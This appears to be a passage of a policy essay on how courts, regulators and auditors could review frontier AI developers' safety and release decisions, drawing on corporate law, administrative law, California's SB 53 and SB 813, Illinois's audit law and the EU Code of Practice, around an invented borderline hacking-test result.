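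Even investors might not want a company to take such risks. Schwarcz cites an argument by the legal scholars Armour and Gordon that diversified shareholders prefer less risk at a company whose failure could damage the whole financial system, presumably because their other holdings would fall too. A pension fund with holdings across the economy should likewise want AI developers to take less risk of a catastrophe. The founders and employees of a private developer may be more willing to take that risk, since much of their wealth can depend on that one company's success.

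One reason for deferring to directors, that unhappy shareholders can vote them out or sell their stock, has almost no force when the public bears the risk. As Schwarcz notes, members of the public can do neither. A developer's customers can go elsewhere, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. The public can vote for legislators, but California's legislators left it to developers to set their own thresholds.

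Market discipline is also weaker. A manager who loses the company's money may lose a bonus, a job or future job prospects, and a fall in the share price makes a takeover more likely. These pressures encourage safety only to the extent that an unsafe release would cost the company money. A privately held developer also has no daily share price and need not fear a hostile bid. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to put new capabilities ahead of thorough safety work. They also report research on nuclear power which found that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge operators by the quality of their governance. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers, but only if they covered enough of the risk to have a financial reason to do so.

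### The case for trusting the developer

Deference looks most attractive where the science is least mature. Nobody yet knows how well a hacking test predicts what criminals will do with an AI model. Two competent evaluators could look at the same 46% result and disagree about whether the committee should release the AI model. If a jury then sided with the evaluator whose view later events supported, it would be punishing the committee for a disagreement nobody could have settled at the time. In terms of the theoretical model, the court's estimate would be too poor for it to use.

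Schwarcz raises a related difficulty in the 2023 article, drawing on the economist Frank Knight. Sometimes people cannot attach even rough probabilities to what may happen, because nothing similar has happened before. In those cases, Schwarcz thinks managers can reasonably do no more than disclose the uncertainty.

Caution can also harm people. A model that a developer holds back might have helped hospitals find flaws in their software or researchers develop a drug. The people who would have benefited never find out, so they do not sue. Liability therefore pushes developers towards delay, even where a release would save more lives than it would take. A delay by a careful developer may also let a less careful one lead the field.

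Engert and Goldlücke do not think suits over missed opportunities would solve this problem. They found that even if shareholders could sue over a safe choice that turned out to be wrong, an informed manager should never be liable for it. Schwarcz wants more protection for the public but rejects the strongest version of the precautionary principle, under which a company must prove that an activity is safe before starting it. He thinks this would block too many reasonable risks and prefers to require a margin of safety.

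These are good reasons for a reviewer not to claim more certainty than the evidence allows. But immature science also makes the developer's judgment less reliable. In the usual reading of the model, a manager who has done the work knows the true odds and the court does not, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the manager. The committee in the invented example knew more than an outsider would, but it did not know whether its AI model was above the 50% line. It could have run a longer test, or added the safeguards while it waited. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to defer to the committee on what the evidence showed, but a much weaker reason to defer to its decision to go ahead without better evidence.

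### Harm that the developer would not pay for

People who buy stock accept the risk that directors will lose their money, but people who live near a hospital have not agreed to let an AI developer put the hospital's computers at risk. A court can in principle compensate shareholders in full because their losses are financial, but it cannot do the same for people who die. Corporate law can tolerate many bad decisions because companies and investors usually recover from them. A society might not recover from a sufficiently bad AI release, in which case it could not correct its rules afterward.

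A developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it does. Suppose the developer that could avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster for $2 million has only $1 billion in assets that victims could collect. Its own expected loss is then $1 million, so it saves money by leaving the safeguards out, even though other people's expected losses are far greater than its savings. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Bruner argues more generally that basic features of the corporation encourage companies to take excessive risks and let them pass the costs to others.

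The largest developers could pay $1 billion and survive, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at that figure and has no upper limit. The nuclear industry has long faced the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability for radiation damage at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit how much damage an accident can do. Others would bear the damage above the cap, so the threat of lawsuits cannot give the operator a strong enough reason to be careful. The same would be true of an AI developer facing a large enough catastrophe, which is an argument for reviewing its decisions before anyone is hurt.

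The usual presumption that directors have no conflict of interest is also doubtful here. Shareholders want a board to seek profit when it decides, for example, whether to build a factory. But when the board decides whether to delay a release for more tests, its desire for profit competes with the safety of people outside the company.

### A duty to the public

Schwarcz developed this point in *Misalignment* for banks so large that their failure could bring down the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to prevent reckless risk-taking by tying bankers' pay to investors' long-term interests. Schwarcz argues that this misses the main problem, which is that investors can profit from risks that are bad for the public, because the public bears much of the cost if the bank collapses. Managers who serve investors perfectly will therefore still take those risks.

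Schwarcz proposes a "public governance duty" that would make managers weigh possible harm to the public against the gains to investors. In his example, a bank's project has an 80% chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20% chance of losing them $20 million, so their expected gain is $36 million. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the bank will fail too, at a public cost of $500 million. The expected public cost is therefore 20% × 10% × $500 million, or $10 million, and the managers may go ahead. If the bank's failure would cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected public cost rises to $30 million. The expected gain would still exceed that cost, but perhaps not by enough, because Schwarcz wants a considerable margin.

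Under such a duty, managers who own stock would have a conflict of interest, because the stock would give them a reason to neglect the public. Schwarcz concludes that the business judgment rule should not fully protect these managers, but he would weaken the rule only modestly because he fears that good people would otherwise refuse the job. Managers would lose the rule's protection if they were grossly negligent, which he defines as failing to take even slight care in assessing harm to the public. Those who followed a reasonable procedure would keep it.

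Since shareholders have no reason to sue over harm to other people, the government would enforce the duty. Private citizens could also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the award, as they already can when someone defrauds the federal government.

The proposal would need changes before it could cover AI. Schwarcz limits it to financial firms, and his draft statute applies only to risks that could make the firm itself fail, because that is how a bank hurts the public. An AI model could kill people while its developer stayed solvent. The test of slight care is also easy to pass. A committee that had read a ten-page summary of a model's dangers would probably satisfy it, even if the summary left out the margin of error. The draft also suggests capping liability at $250,000 per decision and making managers pay at least 10% themselves. At the cap, that minimum is $25,000, which would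 not worry an executive whose stock is worth millions.

The calculation is sensitive to probabilities that are hard to estimate. In the 2023 article, Schwarcz imagines a bank's project with a 5% chance of failing, a 5% chance that its failure would sink the bank, and a 1% chance that the bank's collapse would set off a financial crisis costing $15.5 trillion. The expected public cost is $387.5 million. If the last probability were 10% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be almost $3.9 billion, and hardly anyone could say with confidence which figure was right. Schwarcz would have managers record their reasoning and let others challenge assumptions that are manifestly unreasonable. That would catch absurd estimates, but managers could still choose plausible ones that favor the project.

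In that article Schwarcz is more hesitant about environmental and other social harm, partly because it is unclear which decisions are dangerous enough to count. He leaves that question to policymakers. For AI, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already provides part of the answer.

### Directors who trust their colleagues

A director with no stock and no bonus may still find it hard to tell a colleague to delay a launch. Velasco, in *Structural Bias and the Need for Substantive Review*, examines structural bias, the tendency of directors to favour one another and the company's management. Directors often share a background, become friends and owe their seats partly to the executives they oversee. Courts have often refused to assume that such ties affect decisions and have asked for proof that they did. Velasco thinks that is a mistake, because no director is truly neutral about whether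 directors should have to answer for what they do.

Velasco proposes that where structural bias is a danger, judges should review the decision itself. They would uphold any reasonable choice and treat an unreasonable one as a breach of duty. This standard is stricter than the business judgment rule and milder than entire fairness. It resembles the enhanced scrutiny that Delaware courts apply to takeovers, but he finds the existing intermediate tests inconsistent and too weak.

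Velasco wants to protect shareholders, not the public, and he accepts that structural bias does not matter in most business decisions. A risky release that enriches both directors and shareholders would not be a problem in his sense. His argument applies more directly when a safety committee must judge the work of executives it knows well, or investigate an incident after approving the release that led to it. In such cases, a list of the members' stock and bonuses would not show every reason they had to be lenient with management.

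His remedy raises the problem of court error, because the judge must decide what was reasonable. In the invented case, the judge would ask whether a reasonable committee could have released the model at 46% without a longer test. If the experts disagreed, the range of reasonable answers would be wide and the committee would probably win, much as it would under the business judgment rule. Velasco's standard would matter mainly in clearer cases, such as when a committee approved a release despite evidence that nearly every expert found alarming.

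### Public benefit corporations

A company can also choose a legal form that requires its directors to consider the public, as OpenAI's business did when it became a public benefit corporation. Section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a company to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

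The statute gives directors wide freedom in striking this balance. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is roughly the business judgment rule plus the test for waste. It gives the same protection to a board that gives up a large profit to delay a dangerous model and to a board that considers the danger, gives it little weight and releases the model.

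Section 365 also departs from Schwarcz on conflicts of interest, since owning the company's stock does not by itself create one. If directors have no other conflict, a failure to balance the interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under a liability waiver, unless the charter says otherwise. The directors of a typical public benefit corporation would therefore owe no damages for such a failure.

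Members of the public whose interests the directors must balance cannot sue to enforce that balance. The statute's public benefit provisions create no duty to them, although they can still sue the company for negligence if it injures them. Under section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock in a private developer worth $500 billion, but only $2 million after it listed, which a modest pension fund could hold.

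Even then, shareholders would not necessarily sue on the public's behalf, because the same section lets them claim that the board was too cautious. Outsiders also will not always know how the board struck the balance. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit and the people it affects, but it must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. The attorneys general who obtained OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions can press the company to keep it, so that rule does not depend on shareholders in this way.

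## What a process standard for safety decisions would ask

An official who wanted to review how a developer reached a safety decision, without remaking it, would need a test that investigators could apply to the developer's records. No American state has enacted one for AI. Corporate law offers a basic design, in which the reviewer presumes good judgment until someone shows a defect in the procedure, but judges developed it for mergers and executive pay. The law on reviewing federal agencies is in some ways a closer model, because agencies have to explain technical decisions about public safety to judges who know less about the subject.

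### What the reviewer would ask for

In the invented case, where the model scored 46% against a 50% threshold with a 6-point margin of error, a reviewer could ask for the following:

- a decision record, made before the release, that shows what the committee had to decide, which options it considered and why it chose this one;
- the evidence that the committee's members saw, together with the fuller results that the staff had;
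- any objections, and the answers to them;
- the members' expertise, their pay, and their ties to people who wanted the release;
- the reasons for any departure from the framework;
- the plan for watching the model after release, and evidence that somebody carried it out.

The reviewer needs both the summary and the full results, because someone who reads only the ten-page summary can't tell that it leaves out the margin of error.

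A process standard should require the committee to answer the objectors' point, but not to agree with them, since requiring agreement would give every engineer a veto. Suppose the engineers wrote that the test understated the model's ability because it allowed only one attempt at each task. The committee would answer this objection if it asked the staff to repeat forty tasks with ten attempts each and recorded that the score barely changed, but not if it wrote only "We have considered these concerns."

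Written objections could then become the most damaging documents in the file, and managers might discourage people from writing them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to outside reviews. A reviewer could partly counter this by interviewing staff whenever a close decision has no recorded objections, instead of treating their absence as a good sign.

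The committee can include insiders, but members whose bonuses depend on the launch date should not cast the deciding votes. At least one member should be able to explain what a 6-point margin means.

Follow-up matters because a committee can approve a release on a condition that everyone later forgets. Here, an obvious plan would have been to run a longer test within weeks and add the safeguards if the result exceeded 50%. If the committee made that plan but nobody ran the test, the minutes of the original meeting would still look fine.

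### The burden of proof and the remedy

Shareholders who challenge a board must produce evidence first, although the company holds nearly all of it. Courts accept this partly because they suspect that some shareholders sue too readily. This rule makes less sense for a public reviewer whose job is to examine the company's records.

A better division of the burden of proof would require the developer to produce the decision record. If the record covered everything on the list, the reviewer would presume that the committee exercised good judgment, and the state would have to prove otherwise. A developer without a record would not get this presumption. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep records, but would not have to prove that every release was wise.

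The state could remove the presumption by showing that the committee never saw an important fact, that nobody answered a serious objection, that a majority had a personal stake in the launch date, or that the developer departed from its framework without giving a reason. It could also show that someone wrote or altered the record afterwards. Trivial defects, such as a misdated slide, should not count, so the state would have to show that the defect could have changed the decision, as the missing margin of error could have.

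Once the presumption is rebutted, the developer could have to show that the release was acceptable on the evidence available at the time, much as directors have to prove entire fairness. Alternatively, the state could penalise only the defective procedure. That would be simpler, but the state might then fine a developer the same amount for poor paperwork on a harmless release as on a dangerous one, without finding out which it was.

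If nobody has been harmed yet, the most useful remedy is probably to make the developer decide again, as courts usually do with agencies. Courts sometimes leave a rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation, depending on how serious the flaw is and how disruptive suspending the rule would be. A regulator could give the committee thirty days to reconsider and require the extra safeguards in the meantime. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it does, anyone may have copied them, so the review would have to come before the release. California would probably need new legislation for any of this, because SB 53's remedy is a civil penalty.

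### Four tests and where the result changes

The most lenient tests a reviewer could apply to the decision are corporate law's tests for bad faith and gross negligence. A committee that honestly tried to do its job passes the bad faith test, but one that saw only the 46% score and never asked how reliable it was might fail the test for gross negligence.

A stricter test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withdrew the order. It had learned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly every car and that people could detach most of these belts, so it doubted the order would save many lives.

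The court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, and five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and the agency had not explained why it rejected an option already in its own rule. The court also refused to consider reasons the government's lawyers supplied afterwards. It did not decide that airbags were the best policy. The department had to decide again, and in 1984 it issued a new version of the requirement.

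The extra safeguards in the invented release are like the airbags because they were already in the developer's framework. Under a *State Farm* test, the committee could decline to use them at 46%, but it would have to explain why, given that the plausible range reached 52%. A committee that read the full results, heard both engineers and then approved the release without giving reasons would fail this test, though it would pass one for gross negligence.

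Juries apply the full reasonableness test in negligence cases. Suppose, as before, that the safeguards would have prevented $5 million in expected harm, and that no other precaution was available. Leaving them out would be unreasonable if they cost $2 million and reasonable if they cost $10 million, regardless of the committee's stated reasons or how carefully it made the decision.

The table assumes that the members honestly believed they were following the framework.

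| Test | Committee saw only the score | Committee saw the margin and objections but gave no reasons | Committee saw both and answered them in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gross negligence | Might fail | Passes | Passes |
| Reasoned explanation | Fails | Fails | Passes if its answers fit the evidence |
| Full reasonableness, safeguards cost $2 million | Fails | Fails | Fails |
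| Full reasonableness, safeguards cost $10 million | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A decision can meet a standard of full reasonableness and still fail one of reasoned explanation. A committee that saw only the score would fail the *State Farm* test even if leaving out the safeguards happened to be right. Failing such a committee is useful for preventing future harm, because a committee that was right by luck will probably be wrong at some point. It is a weakness when deciding who should pay for past harm, since the harm would have followed from a reasonable decision anyway.

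The *State Farm* test would need some changes to suit AI developers. An agency normally publishes its proposals and receives comments, so outsiders can point out what it has missed. A developer's file contains only what its own people put there, so a reviewer who read nothing else could miss whatever the committee missed. Meeting the test also takes time. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that judicial review pushed the highway safety agency away from making rules and towards ordering recalls, which were easier to defend in court. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring full written reasons only for close decisions, such as when the margin of error crosses the threshold or a member of the safety staff has objected.

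### SB 53's good-faith exception

SB 53 contains language that sounds like the business judgment rule. A developer does not violate the ban on false or misleading statements if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Honesty alone therefore does not protect the developer. The reasonableness requirement is much stricter than a gross negligence standard.

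The exception is also narrow, because it covers only what a developer says. Suppose the framework required the developer to allow for measurement error, and a spokesperson who had not checked announced that the release complied. The announcement was honest but probably not reasonable, so the exception would not apply. Even if the spokesperson had checked carefully and made an understandable mistake, the exception would excuse only the announcement. The release would still breach the framework, and the act has no good-faith defence for that breach.

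SB 53 is stricter than corporate law about whether a developer kept its promises, but it sets no standard for how well the developer made decisions that its framework leaves open.

### What the Illinois auditors will judge

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law, SB 315, otherwise follows the California and New York acts closely. It has the same exception for good-faith statements. The annual audits and the Illinois duty to publish and follow a framework both begin on January 1, 2028.

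The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to report on several matters:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow its own framework;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of why they happened and recommendations for better compliance;
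- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them real power;
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff.

Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

The auditor must check that the developer carried out the review of safeguards described in its framework, but need not agree with the conclusion. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place, the risk assessments are correct or a release was sensible. The audit is an adherence review that includes some process review, because it also assesses internal controls.

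For the invented release, an Illinois auditor would probably report that the developer complied, because 46% is below 50%. A diligent auditor might add that summaries for the committee omit margins of error and that nobody has to answer written objections. Both are plausible weaknesses in internal controls, but the act mentions neither, and another auditor could leave them out.

The act also gives the state less than it would need for a full process review. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report while a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the act has no similar requirement for the committee's own papers. The developer sends the Attorney General a redacted copy of the report and may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents.

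These restrictions are meant to keep reviewers from misusing what they find. Homewood and colleagues describe how someone from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

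A developer that does not have an audit or does not follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Passing the audit does not reduce its other legal duties, so a hospital suing over the invented release could still argue that the developer was negligent.

### Voluntary compliance reviews

Developers can also invite outside reviews when no law requires them. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to deal with the risk. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews.

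Such reviews vary widely in depth. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues outline, an accounting firm compares the written framework with organisation charts and published documents. The company then publicly acknowledges the review and delays nothing. In the most thorough version, the reviewers also interview staff and examine code and monitoring systems, and the company postpones certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

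The thorough version also turns the framework into a list of controls, which are specific actions that someone can check were completed. For example, a promise to "review test results before release" might become a requirement that a named official confirm that the committee received the full results, including the margin of error. To write a control for the 50% threshold, the reviewers would have to ask whether it refers to the measured score or the model's true ability. The developer would then have to settle the ambiguity before it had a 46% result and a launch date to protect. This is a practical advantage over audits that leave ambiguous wording alone, although a developer could still choose the more convenient meaning.

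### Whether California presumes reasonable care

For part of 2025, California legislators considered giving certified developers something close to a business judgment rule against claims by injured people. The March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

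The May version replaced immunity with a presumption. The Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a model held this certification at the time of an injury, the court would presume the developer had exercised reasonable care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

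This presumption might have been weaker than it sounds. An injured person already has to prove negligence, so if any credible contrary evidence defeated the presumption, a plaintiff with a competent expert witness would have been in much the same position as without it. The certificate could still have influenced juries and settlements, and courts might have demanded stronger evidence than the wording suggests.

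CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators removed the presumption of reasonable care when they replaced the certifying organisations with a different scheme. Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no such presumption. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that somebody performed an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

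A developer can therefore tell a jury that it had an audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it. The provision mentions only that an audit took place, not its findings. But a developer that relied on an audit in court would probably have to let the other side show what the auditor found, including any recommendations the developer had ignored.

The act also does not require audits. It gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The audits the act defines examine the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law, so they mostly concern adherence and process.

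### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Fathom, an AI policy organisation, sponsored SB 813. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a similar idea. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote it, but he wrote in a personal capacity. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members once a year. In return, members could not be sued for harm caused by other people misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

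Ball's main reason is that judges and randomly chosen jurors, with no special knowledge of AI, would otherwise write the first important safety standards. He also compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are not normally liable for their customers' crimes.

Ball's proposal would allow stricter review before a release than after harm. Before a release, the private body could apply demanding technical standards, such as a rule that a score must be below the threshold by more than its margin of error. Experts would then be reviewing the substance of the decision, and the invented model would fail that rule. After harm, a court could consider only recklessness, deceit and gross negligence. If criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would probably lose its suit unless the committee had seen only the 46% score, and it might lose even then.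 The scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, because Ball leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including escapes during testing.

Much depends on how strict the private bodies are, and developers would have a reason to join the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection. He admits this is a blunt instrument. The commission might hesitate to use it if most of the industry had joined the same body. Ball also offers milder versions of the protection, including a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for harm above a threshold such as $500 million.

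An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered developers protection without requiring a certifier. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would free a developer from liability for critical harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would only have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and follow the protocol before release. The developer in the invented case followed its framework, so a claim for harm on that scale would fail without proof of intent or recklessness. The court would not consider whether the threshold was sensible or the committee was careful. Of the three arrangements, this one gives the public the least in return, because a developer could gain near-immunity by following a protocol it wrote itself.

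### Reviews that reach the decision itself

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a *State Farm* test. Developers can sign the voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set criteria in advance for deciding whether a severe risk is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin for uncertainty. Before they put a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting its risks. They must also explain what conditions would invalidate that justification, how they made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

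To satisfy this duty, the invented committee would have to explain why a 4-point margin was enough when the test's error was 6 points, not just point out that 46 is less than 50. The duty to explain concerns process, but the European Commission can also examine the substance. Under the AI Act, it can conduct its own evaluations of a model, demand further safeguards, restrict the model's availability and fine providers. The developer still has an advantage, because it writes the criteria that the AI Office will first use to assess its explanation.

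California legislators considered going further, to substantive review. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a draft under which a state commission would write an "advanced safety standard". In optional audits, auditors would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate, given the system's likely uses and the severity of possible harm. The enacted text does not include the standard.

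The same analysis describes a plan that Anthropic published in June 2026. Under the plan, the law would require developers of advanced models to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would assess the quality of the report's information and reasoning, and say whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the overall risk. Such disagreement concerns substance, but this part of the plan would not let the evaluator stop a release. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards.

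Requiring safety cases would place the heaviest demands on a developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long relied on them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The company bears the burden of persuading the reviewer, whereas the business judgment rule places the burden of proof on shareholders.

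In the invented release, the main claim might be that the model would not give serious attackers much help even without the extra safeguards. The developer would have to show that the test covers the skills a serious attack needs, that the staff got the model to perform at its best, that users could not greatly improve its performance with better tools, and that its ability is below the dangerous level. A score of 46% is mainly evidence about the last point, and if the dangerous level starts at 50%, a range that extends to 52% leaves even that point uncertain.

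A competent reviewer would therefore reject the case as it stood, and could do so before anyone was harmed. The developer could fix it by running a test four times as long, which would cut the margin of error to 3 points. If the score stayed at 46%, the whole range would then be below the threshold. The developer could also add the safeguards and argue that they work.

The reviewer has to judge whether each step of the argument is sound, and experts may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the test. The developer also chooses which evidence to present. A reviewer might have to repeat part of the test to find out whether the staff got the model to perform at its best, and neither California nor Illinois requires anyone to do so.

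## Whether process review would lead to more specific frameworks

Process review might lead developers to put more numbers in their frameworks. A developer's lawyers word its framework with the later review in mind, and they would have less reason to replace a number such as "50%" with a word such as "appropriate" if the reviewer forgave departures from the framework that the developer had made carefully.

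### The premises

The argument depends on six premises:

1. Developers choose their own wording, as SB 53 allows.
2. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, or at least easier to prove broken.
3. The expected cost of breaking promises is large enough to influence the wording.
4. Specific wording has some value to the developer, but less than that expected cost.
5. Under process review, a developer that departs from its framework for good, recorded reasons usually escapes punishment.
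6. Reviewers can tell such departures from careless or deliberate ones.

If the first five are true, process review reduces the drawbacks of specific wording, and developers should use more of it. If the sixth is false, they would write clearer promises but have less reason to keep them.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose a developer can word a promise about safeguards either specifically, with a test score, or vaguely. Each year it has a 20% chance of missing the specific promise and a 2% chance of missing the vague one. A sanctioned miss costs $10 million in penalties, legal fees and lost trust. Specific wording is worth $1 million a year, because customers and staff think better of the company. (All these figures are invented.)

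An adherence reviewer sanctions every miss, so the specific promise costs the developer 20% of $10 million, or $2 million a year, while the vague one costs $200,000. Being specific costs an extra $1.8 million, which is more than the $1 million benefit, and the developer therefore writes a vague promise.

Suppose reviewers consider the reasons for each miss and sanction only 30% of misses. The cost of being specific falls to $540,000, and the developer writes a specific framework. But a developer that breaks its promise on purpose also has only a 30% chance of being sanctioned, so the expected cost of a deliberate breach falls from $10 million to $3 million. If an early release without the promised safeguards were worth $5 million, the developer would keep its promise under adherence review but break it if reviewers considered reasons.

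Choosing a different percentage does not solve this. The developer writes a specific framework only if reviewers sanction fewer than about 56% of misses, and at that rate a deliberate breach costs just $5.6 million. To do better, reviewers have to treat careful misses differently from careless or deliberate ones. Suppose they sanction 5% of careful misses and 80% of the others. If three-quarters of the developer's misses are careful, reviewers sanction about 24% of its misses overall.

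| What reviewers sanction | Yearly price of being specific | Expected cost of a deliberate breach | What the developer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every miss | $1.8 million | $10 million | Vague promise |
| 30% of all misses | $0.54 million | $3 million | Specific promise |
| 5% of careful misses, 80% of others | $0.43 million | $8 million | Specific promise |

The result also depends on what share of the developer's misses are careful. If only a quarter were, reviewers would sanction 61% of its misses, specific wording would cost $1.1 million, and the developer would choose vague wording. It would choose specific wording only if more than about a third of its misses were careful. Careful developers would therefore tend to include numbers in their frameworks and careless ones would tend to avoid them, so regulators could infer something about a developer's care from the wording alone.

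This requires reviewers to keep the two sanction rates far apart, even though a careless developer will try to make its file look careful. If reviewers could not detect procedure followed only for show, the third row would look much like the second.

### Costs that leniency does not reduce

The $10 million figure for a miss is ten times SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If a miss cost only one such penalty, specific wording would cost at most $180,000 a year under strict adherence review, and the developer would already have chosen it. The third premise therefore holds only if a miss involves several violations or leads to other large costs, such as those from lawsuits and bad publicity.

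Lenient review does little to reduce the harm from bad publicity. Suppose $8 million of the cost of a miss comes from the public accusation, whatever officials later decide, and only $2 million from the official sanction. If reviewers then sanction 30% of misses instead of all of them, the expected cost of being specific falls only from $1.8 million to about $1.55 million, and the developer still writes a vague framework.

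The calculation also assumes that somebody discovers every miss. When legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* judged that catching a developer would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. If only 40% of misses were discovered, specific wording would cost $720,000, and the developer would choose it even under strict adherence review.

If audits then raised the discovery rate to 90%, the price would rise to $1.62 million, and the developer would have a reason to remove the numbers from its framework. If this reasoning is right, some frameworks will become vaguer as the Illinois audits of 2028 approach, unless developers expect the state to forgive departures that were made carefully. The auditors' explanations of deviations would give the state some basis for doing so.

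A developer that notices a badly placed threshold can already avoid some misses by revising its framework before the release. Process review would help most with misses that nobody foresaw.

### Vague wording before the law

The evidence does not suggest that developers wrote more precisely before there were penalties, which we would expect if fear of penalties makes them write vaguely. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the business-focused developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

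Companies lost points for leaving subjects out as well as for being vague, and they were held to the demanding standard of industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Immature science cannot fully explain the low scores if at least one competitor had already committed to more on so many criteria.

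Much of the wording would be hard for a regulator to enforce. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows the same pattern. The company revised it in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called the safeguard standard for "High" capability "super vague" because OpenAI required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements for what that phrase means in practice. Both claims could be true if the earlier version was even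 looser.

So fear of SB 53 cannot fully explain why developers wrote vague frameworks. They may have expected a similar law, or worried about ordinary lawsuits over misleading statements. They may also have wanted room to change their minds as tests improved. If that was the main reason, lenient review would do little to make frameworks more specific. A developer that would pay $200,000 a year to avoid committing to a number will write vaguely even if reviewers never penalize anyone.

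### Separate documents for the law

A developer can also write a voluntary safety policy separate from the document it uses to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary policy describing what it considers best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

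The compliance framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it includes a tiered system for evaluating models. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their safety practices. But the act requires developers to follow only the practices they put in their compliance frameworks. Anthropic can change its voluntary policy without the justification that the act requires for changes to the framework.

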